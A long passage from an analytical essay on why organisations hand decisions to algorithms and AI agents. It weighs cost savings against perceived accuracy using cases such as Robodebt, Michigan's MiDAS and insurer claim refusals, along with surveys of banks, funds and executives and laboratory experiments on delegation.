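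On the same figures, an insurer has little financial reason to pay for careful review. Suppose a doctor's review costs $10 and catches every wrongful refusal, and one refusal in ten is wrong. Catching each error then costs $100, which is worth spending to save a patient $500. But the insurer would spend the $100 and also give up the $498.50. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers change this calculation, but they usually come years later and only if somebody notices a pattern.

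Appeals can also fail to correct the rule even when people win them. Under Robodebt, each successful appeal cancelled one debt but left the averaging in place for everybody else. The Royal Commission concluded that individual reviews could have no noticeable effect on a failure of that size.

### Why reversal rates do not measure errors

If most appeals succeed, it is tempting to conclude that most of the original decisions were wrong. But the people who appeal are not a random sample. Let e be the true error rate, a the chance that a person appeals against a wrong decision and b the chance that a person appeals against a right one. If every appeal reaches the correct result, the share of appeals that succeed is

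e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)·b).

This equals the error rate only when a and b are the same. In the following examples, an insurer refuses 10,000 claims.

| | Few errors, but the right people appeal | Many errors, but the wrong people appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful refusals | 50 | 50 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 9 | 200 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 85% | 20% |
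| True error rate | 10% | 50% |

The second pattern could arise if the mistakes mostly affect people who are too ill to appeal or never receive a proper notice. Neither reversal rate is useful for comparing the algorithm with the staff it replaced unless the same kinds of people appeal the decisions of both.

Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) mistakenly gives MiDAS an error rate of 92% because only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. The figure happens to be close to the 93% that the agency later found among cases the software had decided alone, but well above the rate of about two-thirds for both batches together. Only a review that included cases in which the claimant had not appealed could show which rate it was closer to.

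Robodebt's defenders and critics both misread the share of people who ended up with a debt after receiving a first letter, which was about 80% in the second half of 2016. Those letters only asked for an explanation, so the other 20% were not an error rate, as critics called them. Some of the 80% had debts merely because they had not replied. The true share of false debts could have been much higher or lower than 20%.

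### Whether officials believed the systems worked

The people in charge may have thought these systems were accurate. If so, their confidence was misplaced, and the cases are evidence for perceived competence rather than cost pressure.

Some of the Robodebt documents support this reading. In a June 2014 minute, the branch that devised the scheme stated that the law already allowed averaging. Two officials who worked on the proposal said in evidence that the department had always used averages, and the Royal Commission found no sign that they knew at the time that the planned use was unlawful. Michael Keenan became the responsible minister in December 2017, and his department later told him that the legal basis was "sound" and that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's ability to calculate debts accurately.

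Other documents are harder to reconcile with honest confidence, especially the 2014 comparison with manual debts, the pilot results and the successive drafts from which references to averaging disappeared. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

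Much of this deception concerned the law, and an official could have thought averaging was unlawful but accurate enough. The evidence about accuracy is strongest for 2017, when, according to the Royal Commission, the minister Alan Tudge knew that the scheme was issuing inaccurate debts. He restored some human involvement by requiring a manual step before the department calculated a debt from averages, so doubts about accuracy had some effect on delegation. But staff still applied the same rule, and between 52% and 66% of the debts raised over the following three financial years involved averaging.

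Michigan's documents give less evidence of what officials believed. In 2015 officials were still saying that MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* suggest that a fault in importing data often left the software without information it needed. That fault looks accidental, but Steve Gray, a former advocate for claimants who later ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that the low share of jobless people receiving benefits was "baked into the system". That share also reflects laws that restricted eligibility before MiDAS began.

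Officials may also have been confident in the system because nobody had checked its findings. Michigan could have reviewed a few hundred fraud findings in the first month and discovered that most were wrong. An agency that collects money from its errors has little financial reason to look for them, so cost pressure can help sustain a sincere belief that the system works.

Most of the insurers' relevant documents are not public. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the California case, and the Senate staff drew on more than 280,000 pages from the three Medicare Advantage insurers, according to RISE Health's *Medicare Advantage prior authorization investigation*. The most informative documents would be any internal estimate of how many refusals were wrong and a record of what managers did after reading it.

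## What organisations say when asked why they delegate

In 2005, Cowan and Cowan (2006) asked American banks why they had adopted credit scoring for small business loans, in *A Survey Based Assessment of Financial Institution Use of Credit Scoring*. Many said that they wanted to measure risk, and hardly any put cutting costs first. These answers are among the hardest evidence to reconcile with the cost explanation. They are also more direct than the evidence from Berger and colleagues, who had to infer banks' motives from how they used their scores.

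### Why banks adopted credit scores

Under contract to the US Small Business Administration, Cowan and Cowan sent a questionnaire to senior credit officers at a sample of 1,500 banks. Of the 327 banks that replied, 154 used credit scores for small business loans, and those 154 banks ranked their reasons for adopting the scores.

| Reason | Ranked first | Ranked in top three | Not ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
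| Quantify the credit evaluation | 42.8% | 62.5% | 32.2% |
| Simplify the loan application | 15.8% | 38.8% | 56.6% |
| Get more information on borrowers cheaply | 10.5% | 32.3% | 62.5% |
| Regulatory pressure | 6.5% | 21.4% | 66.9% |
| Competitive pressure | 3.3% | 8.5% | 78.3% |
| Reduce underwriting costs | 2.6% | 15.0% | 75.2% |
| Sell the loans to other lenders | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.2% |

*Shares of banks that used scores. The table leaves out "other" reasons.*

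Cowan and Cowan label the last column "not important", which is slightly too strong, because the questionnaire told banks to leave a reason blank if it was unimportant or if they had not considered it. The percentages of banks ranking each reason first, including "other" reasons, add up to only about 91%, so some banks may have skipped the question. If they did, leaving them out would lower the figure for cost reduction only from 75% to about 73%.

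The list also splits cost pressure between several reasons. A simpler application saves staff time, so it belongs with cost reduction, and 18.4% of banks put one of these two reasons first. Counting cheap information as a cost reason raises the total to 28.9%, still well below the 42.8% that put quantifying the evaluation first.

A bank may want a score for reasons other than accuracy, because a score also helps it treat similar applicants alike and charge riskier ones more. But of the 130 banks that answered a question about whether scoring had improved their credit decisions, 87 said it had made them better and only two said it had made them worse.

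Doubts about accuracy also kept other banks from using credit scores. Among the 173 banks that did not use them, 67 said that they lacked confidence in the scores and 77 said that their loans did not lend themselves to scoring. Another 26 respondents wrote that their loan officers could judge credit at least as well. Only 22 banks mentioned expense. Another reason, low loan volume, was given by 47 banks and is arguably also about cost, because a bank that makes few loans saves little by scoring them. Even counting both, at most 69 banks gave a cost reason, while at least 77 doubted the scores or their fit with the bank's loans.

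The survey has some ordinary weaknesses. Cowan and Cowan had expected 80% of the banks to reply but only 22% did, so those banks may not be typical. Nearly half of the banks that used scores had started by 1999, so their credit officers may have been explaining someone else's choice. The respondent's job probably matters too. A senior credit officer is responsible for whether borrowers repay, and would naturally think of a score as a measure of risk. The same bank's finance director might have thought of it as a way to process more loans with fewer people.

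### Advice on large loans, decisions on small ones

Most of these banks used scores only as advice, which is a bigger problem for the question of delegation. In Cowan and Cowan's survey, 106 banks said they did not automatically approve or reject loans of any size, and at most 42 said they did. The survey therefore mainly explains why banks bought an extra piece of information.

The banks that delegated may have had different motives from the rest. About 38 banks ranked cost reduction at all, and these could be largely the same banks as the 42 or fewer that let a score decide. The published tables do not show how much the two groups overlap. However, only about four banks ranked cost reduction first, so most of the delegating banks must have given another main reason.

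The way banks used the scores fits the cost explanation better than the reasons they gave. Automatic decisions were concentrated on the smallest loans:

| Size of loan | Banks that let a score decide | Banks that used a score as part of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 26 | 62 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 5 | 58 |
| $100,000 to $250,000 | 5 | 63 |
| $250,000 to $1 million | 0 | 58 |
| No dollar limit | 6 | 66 |

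*Banks could choose more than one size.*

Manual processing takes a much larger share of the income from a small loan than from a large one. A bank that believed a score alone was more accurate than its loan officers would have little reason to stop relying on it at $50,000, because better decisions would be worth even more on larger loans. The limit makes sense if the bank thought the score alone was somewhat less accurate, but that on small loans the saving in staff time was worth the extra mistakes, as the cost condition predicts.

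Banks consulted scores about equally often for loans of every size, which is decent evidence for the cost explanation. If they had instead thought that scores worked well for small loans and badly for large ones, we would expect them to have consulted scores less often on larger loans. That view would have been plausible, because most banks scored only the owner's personal credit, which is probably a weaker guide to a larger business. The evidence is not conclusive, because a bank may still look at a score that it would never rely on.

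Cowan and Cowan also tested which characteristics predicted that a bank would use scores. Banks with more of their assets in loans were more likely to use them, and banks with more farm loans were less likely to. Neither a bank's size nor its volume of small business loans made a significant difference, although high volume should make scoring more worthwhile if the aim is to save labour. These measures overlap a good deal, so the effect of each is hard to detect. They found weaker evidence that banks with more bad business loans were more likely to use scores, as we would expect if banks wanted to judge risk better. But the bad-loan figures are from 2005, after nearly all of these banks had adopted scoring, so those losses cannot have prompted the decision.

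### Why investment firms use trading algorithms

Investment firms also rank several reasons for using algorithms above low prices. The TRADE's *Algorithmic Trading Survey* (2026) asked hedge funds, which can bet on prices falling as well as rising, why they use algorithms, and The TRADE asked long-only funds, which buy and hold, the same question. Both kinds of fund chose ease of use most often, followed in slightly different orders by consistent execution, less effect on the market price and higher trader productivity. Out of 13 reasons, lower commission rates came fifth among hedge funds and tenth among long-only funds.

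But algorithms can also reduce costs other than commissions. Software that is easy to use and makes traders more productive saves labour, so these reasons count as cost pressure even if the fund pays the same commission. Reducing the effect on the market price also saves money, but it does so through better trading, so it counts as competence. Sorting all 13 reasons this way gives the following totals.

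| Type of reason | Reasons included | Hedge funds | Long-only funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly cost | Ease of use, trader productivity, lower commissions | 30% | 28% |
| Mainly competence | Consistency, less market impact, anonymity, better prices, sophisticated order routing, results that match estimates | 46% | 46% |
| Both | Speed, monitoring, customisation, data on order routing | 24% | 26% |

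*Shares of all the answers given.*

Anonymity counts as a competence reason because a fund gets better prices when other traders cannot see what it is buying. Speed counts as both a cost reason and a competence reason, since delay often makes a trade worse. Monitoring and routing data make the algorithm cheaper to check and may also help the trader correct it.

Competence reasons received more answers in total than cost reasons, but largely because the list offered six competence reasons and only three cost reasons. The average cost reason attracted 10% of hedge funds' answers, compared with less than 8% for the average competence reason. A list with more reasons about saving time could easily have reversed the totals. The rankings of individual reasons are more reliable, and of the four most popular, two are about saving labour and two are about trading well.

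The figures are also shares of answers rather than of funds, so a low percentage does not mean that few funds care about commissions. If the average hedge fund chose six reasons, about 53% of the funds would have chosen lower commissions, which made up 8.76% of answers, and 70% would have chosen ease of use.

The TRADE's respondents are customers rating their algorithm suppliers, so the surveys leave out investors who do not use algorithms. More than half of the funds in each survey trade most of their value by algorithm, so they are probably heavier users than investors as a whole. The surveys also leave out the brokers' motives. When a fund sends an order to an algorithm, it is often the broker that saves a trader's wages, and the fund may know or care little about that.

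### How much authority AI agents have

Surveys of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, focus more on how much authority organisations hand over than on why. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) and the economic research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government for EY's first "Trust in Agentic AI" survey, published in December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents could start financial transactions at 21% of organisations and sign and carry out contracts at 19%.

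Only 6% had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. At least 35% of the organisations therefore let agents make important decisions without all of these controls in place. Some of them may still have supervised those decisions. An organisation that closely supervised the one agent that approves payments, but ignored 20 that summarise meetings, would fall outside the 6%. About 65% said they could stop an agent or revoke its access immediately.

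EY found that 99% of organisations had seen at least one problem or near miss with their agents in the previous year that required somebody to step in, though it did not ask how serious these were. Organisations were therefore not delegating because their agents had a clean record. When asked for their three main barriers to using agents, 55% included reliability or judgement. This fits both the perceived-competence and cost-pressure explanations, since doubts about competence held some deployments back, but many organisations delegated important decisions anyway.

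The closest evidence of motive in these results comes from a question about benefits. Among organisations with the full set of controls, 64% named savings of time or cost on particular tasks as a leading benefit, compared with 39% of the others. The overall figure is about 40%, but it is not really comparable with the 2.6% of banks that put cost reduction first in 2005, because a benefit that an organisation has noticed may not be the reason it bought the system. Still, the contrast suggests that people are willing to mention savings when asked about benefits.

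Leaders were more cautious in a July 2025 survey of 603 of them by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. Only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, according to Fortune (2025). But in another article on the same survey, Fortune (2025) reported that 86% planned to invest more in agents over the next two years. The gap between this 6% and EY's 41% is not evidence that trust soared, because a manager can let an agent approve refunds without fully trusting it to run the company's finances.

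*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that organisations became more reluctant to let AI agents change live software without human approval. It draws on an August survey of agent reliability by VentureBeat, a technology news site. Among organisations that used autonomous agents, 56% either let some changes go live after automated tests alone or were working towards this within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

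If the shift is real, it supports the competence explanation. Of the organisations that tested their AI before release, 61% had seen a system pass and then fail in front of customers within the past year, which would be a good reason to keep a person involved. However, VentureBeat surveyed a different group of volunteers each month, with only 140 in August. Use of OpenAI's testing tools also appeared to jump from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. Companies rarely change their software that quickly, so the August respondents may have come from a different sort of company. Plumb points out that the fall also appeared among people with the final say on buying AI, but they too were different people each month.

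The 56% also combines the 24% of companies that were only building towards unreviewed changes with the 32% that already allowed them for particular low-risk agents or changes. The combined figure could fall because some companies dropped their plans, even if none took authority back from an agent.

### Executives and their staff

People higher up in organisations seem to trust AI more. In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who used AI at work. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of staff who managed nobody. Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, gives much the same figures from the same survey, so they are not independent confirmation.

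Charter asked people to compare AI with themselves, not with the workers it would replace, such as claims handlers or software testers. Their answers therefore don't show that executives think AI is better than their employees. An executive could prefer AI's view of a market to their own and still think it would be very bad at handling claims.

Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, suggests that executives and their staff see AI do different work. Executives need quick answers to broad questions, and AI produces good summaries. Their staff more often need the right answer to one specific problem, where AI does less well. If Elliott is right, the person who approves the delegation may sincerely overestimate how well the system does the job, much as Amazon's headquarters had more confidence in its staffing software than its warehouse managers did.

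ITPro's *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them* reports a similar gap, found in research by TeamViewer, a software company. More than six in ten executives said they would trust AI to make decisions without human oversight, compared with four in ten IT decision-makers. Neither survey shows what the executives did. As Peck notes, Charter measured reported trust, not whether people followed AI's advice on anything important.

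### Answers that suit the audience

Several organisations behind these surveys sell something that the results help promote. Workato, which makes automation software, and Amazon's cloud business paid for the Harvard survey. EY sells advice on controlling AI, advertised in its *Know Your AI* (2023), and the headline on its December press release linked better controls with greater savings. The 6% of organisations with those controls number only about 105, and they may have saved more because they were already better run. EY (2026) had already announced in September that adoption was outpacing oversight, based on a poll of 202 senior AI decision-makers at large American companies.

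A sponsor can influence a survey's message without falsifying anything, by choosing what to ask and which number to put first. EY's December survey would have sounded much more reassuring if it had led with the finding that two-thirds of organisations could stop an agent at once. The Small Business Administration had no scoring software to sell, which is a reason to take the bank survey more seriously than most of the newer ones.

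Respondents also have an interest in how their answers sound. A credit officer talking to researchers who work for a government agency sounds more prudent saying that the bank wanted to measure risk than saying that it wanted to employ fewer underwriters. But misreporting would have to be very common to overturn the result. If cutting costs had been the main reason at 30% of the banks, more than nine in ten of those banks would have had to give a different answer.

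Which reason sounds respectable also depends on the audience. Freddie Mac promotes its software to lenders largely on cost, because lenders want to hear about savings. When Meta replaced reviewers with language models, it stressed accuracy in public, while insiders talked to the Financial Times about savings. An executive who has just spent heavily on AI agents has good reason to tell a consultant that they save money. Organisations can therefore exaggerate cost as a motive as well as hide it.

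An answer is more convincing when it does not flatter the person giving it. SAS, which sells data and AI software, commissioned a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries. According to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026), nearly 90% said that agents played some part in making decisions at their organisations, but only 66% said that they trusted such systems. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have worked somewhere that used agents in decisions, but did not trust agents. Some may have used the agents only for advice, and others may have had no say in buying them.

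## What happens to delegation when cost or accuracy changes

The best way to separate cost pressure from perceived competence would be to change one and leave the other alone. Suppose researchers could offer the same kind of algorithm to thousands of similar organisations, and choose at random what each one pays per decision and how many errors the algorithm makes. Each organisation would know both figures and decide whether to let the algorithm settle cases. The results might look like this:

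| Price per decision | Algorithm gets 5% of cases wrong | Algorithm gets 7% of cases wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 70% of organisations delegate | 50% delegate |
| $4.20 | 60% delegate | 40% delegate |

*Invented figures.*

Adding $4 to the price cuts delegation by 10 percentage points, and adding two percentage points to the error rate cuts it by 20. One extra point of error therefore has the same effect as a $4 price increase. If each error does $1,000 of harm, an extra point adds an average of $10 of harm per case, so these organisations act as though they bear 40% of that harm. If they actually bear 20%, they care more about accuracy than their own finances would justify, and perceived competence matters in its own right. If they bear 80%, they care less about accuracy than their finances would justify.

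Nobody appears to have tested this experimentally in real organisations. The refinancing boom of 1998 and YouTube's loss of its reviewers in 2020 both made staff scarce quite suddenly, but other things changed at the same time. Most of the other evidence comes from studying labour costs, beliefs about accuracy or the price of AI separately.

### When labour gets more expensive

A higher minimum wage makes workers more expensive without making machines any better. Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, used American data from 1980 to 2015 to study how it affects jobs that employers could automate, among people with no more than a high school education. They measured how routine each occupation was as

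routine task intensity = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract).

The three terms measure how much of the work follows a repeated sequence, how much needs less predictable physical actions, and how much needs high-level thinking. Machinists have a high combined score and bus drivers a low one. Lordan and Neumark counted occupations in the top third as automatable, then looked at how the share of these jobs changed when minimum wages rose.

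A 10% rise in the minimum wage cut automatable jobs' share of employment by about 1%, from an average of 30% to about 29.7%. In manufacturing the effect was nearly twice as large, with the share falling from 41% to about 40.3%. These changes are small, but they are in the direction expected if cost pressure leads organisations to automate.

The study did not observe any machines. This is a large gap because a factory that moves abroad cuts the same jobs as one that installs robots, and a shop can pass the work to its customers, as petrol stations did with self-service pumps.

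Automating a job is also different from delegating a decision. A robot arm can replace a welder without making any decision that a person used to make. UPS gave software control of its drivers' routes but kept the drivers, so a count of driving jobs would not have shown the change. Routine mental work involves more decision authority than routine manual work does. Lordan and Neumark cite research by Aaronson and Phelan, covering 1999 to 2009, which found that higher minimum wages led to job losses in routine mental work but not in routine manual work.

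Ageing changes the supply of labour more than most minimum wage rises do. In the model that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) set out in *Demographics and Automation*, a firm uses an available machine when

W / A > P,

where W is the wage, A is how productive a worker is relative to the machine and P is the cost of renting the machine. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and does one and a half times as much as a machine. The same output costs $20 in wages, so the firm keeps the worker if the machine costs $22. If a shortage of workers pushes the wage up to $36, the labour cost rises to $24 and the firm switches, although the machine is no better than before.

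Acemoglu and Restrepo compared countries' use of industrial robots between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. When this ratio rose by 10 percentage points, a country typically gained 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, just over half the average increase of three. Ageing alone explained about 35% of the differences between countries. Automation might affect migration, and so the age of the workforce, but the result was very similar when they predicted ageing from past birth rates.

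This is good evidence that scarce labour leads to automation, though it doesn't hold competence fully fixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that younger and middle-aged workers are better at physical production work than older ones. An ageing workforce can therefore raise W and lower A, if the only people a factory can hire are less suited to the job. In the example, a fall in A from 1.5 to 1.2 would make the firm switch even at the old wage.

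Ageing had no effect on the adoption of computers, which credit scoring and content moderation run on. This supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation, because a shortage of factory workers is not a reason to automate office work. But it also means that the effect on robots may be weak evidence of how lenders or benefits agencies respond to a shortage of their own staff.

They also cite studies of narrower labour shortages. When the United States stopped admitting temporary Mexican farm workers known as braceros, farms adopted mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that were easier to mechanise. In the 1980s, metalworking plants adopted more automation in American cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants.

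These studies support the left side of the cost condition, the saving on wages, but none shows that firms accepted worse work to get it or measures how much more error they would tolerate. Manufacturers pay for most of their own bad welds, so the machines were probably already good enough before labour became scarce.

### When people think the algorithm is accurate

Psychologists have paid more attention to how people respond to an algorithm's performance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, a tendency they called algorithm aversion. They also found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output. Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, and called this algorithm appreciation. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments,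 mainly from 2020 onwards, and concluded that neither tendency holds in general. People reject useful systems in some settings and rely too much on bad ones in others.

Algorithm aversion can lead people to reject a system that would do better than they would. This is consistent with the competence explanation, which concerns perceived competence, because people who see a system fail have an obvious reason to think less of it. Suppose an algorithm gets 7% of cases wrong and the person watching it would get 10% wrong. After 20 cases, there is a 77% chance that the person has seen it make at least one mistake. A manager who sat through one demonstration might well conclude that the algorithm is worse, while an organisation that counts errors over thousands of cases would learn that it is better.

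*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested the link between belief and delegation more directly. Participants could hand questions about grammar, travel and images to an AI. In all three tasks, those who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were substantially more likely to delegate. The link was strongest for grammar and weakest for images. General trust in automation also increased delegation, but knowing more about AI had no reliable effect.

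Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. If the evidence justified raising an estimate of the AI's accuracy from 60% to 80%, a typical participant would have raised it to about 70%. Delegation could therefore respond slowly when software becomes more or less accurate, even if it depended only on perceived competence.

Control over the result also affects delegation. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had participants play firms that competed on price. Some could commit to a pricing algorithm at the start of each round of competition, while others received its recommendations and could override them. Participants delegated more when they could override. This fits the competence explanation, because someone who can correct the same algorithm's worst mistakes can expect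 better results from it, but it also fits a simple dislike of giving up control. Although the algorithm had learned to keep prices high, prices were lower in both groups than among participants who set prices without it, which suggests that delegating was not especially good for profits.

People also consider the worker the AI would replace. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), 800 people assigned tasks to an AI or a human worker. They weighed how well each would perform against how much the human would enjoy the task, and gave the worker's experience more weight when the task sounded unpleasant. This concern for the worker resembles the argument for sparing moderators the most disturbing posts, and is a separate motive from cost pressure and perceived competence.

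### From the laboratory to the firm

These experiments may make accuracy look more important to organisations than it is. Participants who are paid for correct answers earn less when they make mistakes, while using the algorithm saves them at most a few seconds of effort. They would therefore base nearly every choice on accuracy, even if they would happily accept more errors for a large saving.

Organisations also differ from individuals in ways that could weaken algorithm aversion. A firm can test software on past cases, and a manager who distrusts it may have to use it anyway. But individuals inside firms still decide whether to check or override a system, as Amazon's warehouse managers did. Laboratory results may therefore apply more to reviewers than to the executives who buy the software.

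*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) comes closer to real organisations, with an experiment on managers at 1,435 German firms. The managers considered a hypothetical vacancy and said how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. The researchers varied the complexity of the work, and managers were less willing to use AI when the work was more complex. Firms have the same reason to save a junior employee's wage in either case, so the managers' reluctance seems to reflect doubts about AI's competence.

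Complex work can be harder to check, and mistakes in it may do more harm, so a manager could prefer a human for complex tasks on cost grounds alone. The researchers found no significant evidence that complexity mattered more or less at firms that had trouble recruiting. If a labour shortage made managers overlook doubts about AI, we would expect complexity to matter less at those firms. But the comparison was exploratory, and it does not show whether recruitment trouble made managers more willing to use AI overall.

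A better test could use the design of *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026). Its participants, answering as job applicants, repeatedly chose between two hiring systems that differed in several ways. One system might wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants and the other 30%, and the AI might decide alone, screen applicants first or only make suggestions. Applicants are harmed by wrongful rejections but save no money when an employer replaces its recruiters. Giving employers the same choices, with a price for each system, would show how many wrongful rejections they would accept to save a given amount.

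### When the price of AI changes

Suppliers of AI models charge businesses by the token, a short piece of text, so researchers can compare what AI costs with how much businesses use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made this comparison in its September 2025 Economic Index. It analysed a million August 2025 records of businesses using Claude through its programming interface, which lets customers' software send work to Claude. In 77% of the records, customers mostly delegated the task rather than working through it with Claude. On Anthropic's chat service, the split was nearly even.

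Businesses used Claude more for expensive tasks than for cheap ones. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks but made up far more of the use. But after adjusting for the type of occupation and how people worked with Claude on similar tasks, Anthropic found that a task costing 1% more had 0.29% less use, so a task that cost twice as much would have about 18% less. Anthropic called this analysis preliminary and concluded that Claude's capabilities and the value created by automation matter more than the cost of using Claude.

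This is weaker evidence against the cost explanation than it seems, because the AI's price has little effect on the saving. In the earlier example of a $12 human decision and a $0.20 algorithmic one, doubling the algorithm's price would cut the saving only from $11.80 to $11.60, which would hardly change anyone's decision. A 10% pay rise for staff would change the saving by six times as much. A business that cared only about saving wages would therefore largely ignore the price of tokens. Those saved wages may be part of the "economic value" that Anthropic thinks drives adoption.

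The figures also compare different tasks rather than the same task at different prices. A programming task costs more because it involves more text, and it may be worth more for the same reason. Anthropic notes that it did not test whether customers respond to competitors' prices. As in the studies of factories, automating a task does not always mean delegating a decision, since a programmer may review Claude's code before anyone uses it.

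Later editions do not settle the matter. In January 2026 Anthropic found that automated use still dominated business traffic. The automated share fell sharply in February's data, but the trade publication PPC Land attributed this to a change in how workflows were classified. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that work typical of better-paid occupations used more tokens. For example, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. This is consistent with people spending more on AI when the labour is more expensive. But users did not simply hand over the better-paid work. They also did more themselves, and conversations about the best-paid work had about one and a half times as many exchanges as those about the worst-paid.

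Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, came closer to measuring the effect of price with accuracy held fixed. When a developer publishes a model openly, several companies can run it and charge different prices. They used daily price differences between companies offering the same model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A company that cut its price by 10% gained slightly more than 10% in use.

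That response is much stronger than the one Anthropic found, but it concerns a different choice. A customer who moves to a cheaper supplier of the same model gives up very little, except perhaps some speed or reliability. The customer has already decided to use AI, so the estimate does not show whether lower prices lead anyone to hand a human decision to AI.

People trade price against capability when they choose between models. At the end of 2025, openly published models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores, but accounted for only about a quarter of use on OpenRouter. Customers may have thought the tests missed something important, or they may have valued privacy, support or a familiar name. Prices for models as capable as GPT-4 had fallen by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, but the average price customers paid per token had stayed roughly constant because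 they spent much of the savings on better models.

But most customers did not buy the best model either. Demirer and colleagues found that about 90% of use went to models scoring 0.6 or less on a capability index, while the best scored above 0.7. Programmers chose models near the top, while people translating text used much weaker ones. *State of AI* (2026), a study of use on OpenRouter, describes a similar division between businesses that pay high prices for critical tasks and hobbyists and developers who choose cheap models. This is roughly what the cost condition predicts, since better accuracy is worth paying for only when mistakes are expensive for the customer.

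DeepSeek R1, an openly published Chinese model released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning and cost $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1-preview. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that use of open and Chinese models rose sharply over the next eighteen months, although use of closed models also kept growing. The rise does not favour either explanation, because both predict that customers will turn to a cheap model once it is nearly as good as an expensive one.

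Researchers may also need to study fixed costs instead of token prices. Economists at a 2026 workshop concluded that the large fixed costs of AI drive firms' decisions to automate, according to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*. The experience of UPS would fit this conclusion, since its managers became much more interested in routing software once it took less work to set up.

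### When delegation takes away responsibility

People may also delegate to avoid responsibility, whatever the cost or accuracy. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested this at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with a choice between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A for seven children. The net donation would go ahead unless the participant switched. Both donations reduce young children's risk of death, and the researchers paid the donation for one participant in ten.

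Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to another participant and others to an AI. Those who delegated would never learn the outcome. The researchers did not tell participants how the AI worked or how good it was. In the first study, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In a second study, with larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Delegating saved the same effort in both cases, so effort cannot explain the gap.

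The second study also made the donation hypothetical for some participants, which reduced their responsibility for it.

| | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated, when the delegate was an AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Delegated, when the delegate was a person | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Rating of AI's ability, when the delegate was an AI | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Rating of AI's ability, when the delegate was a person | 2.47 | 2.47 |

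*Ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.*

Real consequences made people more likely to delegate to an AI but less likely to delegate to a person. People also rated AI's ability more highly when the consequences were real, but only if they could delegate to an AI. Hüholt and Szech conclude that participants wanted to give up responsibility and persuaded themselves that the AI was good at moral decisions to justify doing so.

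If that is right, perceived competence can result from the wish to delegate as well as cause delegation. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. People may therefore sincerely say they delegated because they trusted the system, even though some of that trust came from wanting to be rid of the decision. This is another reason to be cautious about surveys in which banks or executives explain why they delegate.

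However, belief ratings rose by only less than a fifth of a point and stayed below the middle of the scale, so self-persuasion probably explains only a little of most people's confidence in AI. Participants also gave their ratings after deciding whether to delegate, so some may have been defending a choice they had already made. Most people in both studies kept the decision for themselves.

Avoiding guilt is different from avoiding blame. Nobody could criticise these participants for their choice, whereas a benefits official or an insurance executive may have to answer to a court. Hüholt and Szech describe earlier experiments in which other people did judge the decision-maker. In one, observers punished decision-makers less for a bad outcome when they had delegated to a machine rather than to a person. In another, observers gave people less credit for delegating to a machine. Someone who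 expects only complaints would then have more reason to use a machine than someone who hopes for praise, which would favour automating refusals and debt collection.

Freisinger and Schneider ran an experiment using a fictional decision about layoffs. Interviews suggested that people delegated to AI mainly to relieve themselves of responsibility. However, people deciding for themselves were keener to delegate than people deciding for somebody else. Managers usually act for an employer, so this motive may be weaker in organisations than the Karlsruhe results suggest.

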